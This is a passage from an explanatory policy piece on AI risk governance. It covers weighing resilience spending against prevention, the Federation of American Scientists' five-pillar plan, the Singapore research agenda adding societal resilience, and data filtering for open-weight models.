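The OECD estimates that 27% of the climate finance that developed countries provide or mobilise for developing ones goes to adaptation. That share is not a target for AI spending. If another £10 million would prevent £50 million of damage when spent on hospital backups, and £20 million when spent on securing model weights, it should go to the backups, whatever share adaptation already receives.

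The comparison with climate change is limited in several ways. Climate scientists can measure emissions in tonnes and estimate how much warming another billion tonnes will cause, but nobody has an equivalent unit for dangerous AI capabilities. Each tonne a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whereas one stolen copy of a dangerous model can undo the work of securing all the others. Unlike a flood, an attacker can also deliberately target the hospital with the weakest security.

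A Dutch water manager may have decades between a signpost and a flood, but a government using the same method for AI may have months. It therefore has to prepare the next measure before it knows whether it will need it.

### Proposals that combine the approaches

The Federation of American Scientists proposes one of the more complete combinations, mostly for the US government. It drew on workshops with more than 300 people, and its funder was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The plan starts with technical expertise inside government, and adds five "pillars":

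- Testing and early warning
- Controls on chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities
- Rules for using AI in high-risk institutions
- Faster development of defensive tools than of offensive ones
- Resilience for when prevention fails

The plan treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and AI may increase all three at once. If each rose by 50%, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high, which is a good reason to work on all three together. Under the plan, resilience must not become an excuse for tolerating preventable dangers. But it leaves governments to decide which indicators should trigger action and when restrictions should expire, and a pathway can't work without those decisions.

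Researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries agreed on another combination after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Their earlier agenda for AI safety research had covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. They added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new agenda is a list of research priorities rather than a policy, and the participants didn't all agree on how to rank them.

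One proposal for open-weight models is that developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a published model never learns it. Its proponents consider this the hardest safeguard to remove after release. They also want DNA orders screened and software patched faster, in case the filtering fails.

If filtering worked well, it would ease the conflict over open weights, because developers could publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model with less information about viruses is less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease. Narayanan and Kapoor count the related technique of removing dangerous abilities from a trained model as nonproliferation, which they think weakens resilience in the long run. That objection is weaker when the missing knowledge is narrow, such as how to make a particular pathogen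 more contagious, and when qualified researchers can still get it elsewhere.
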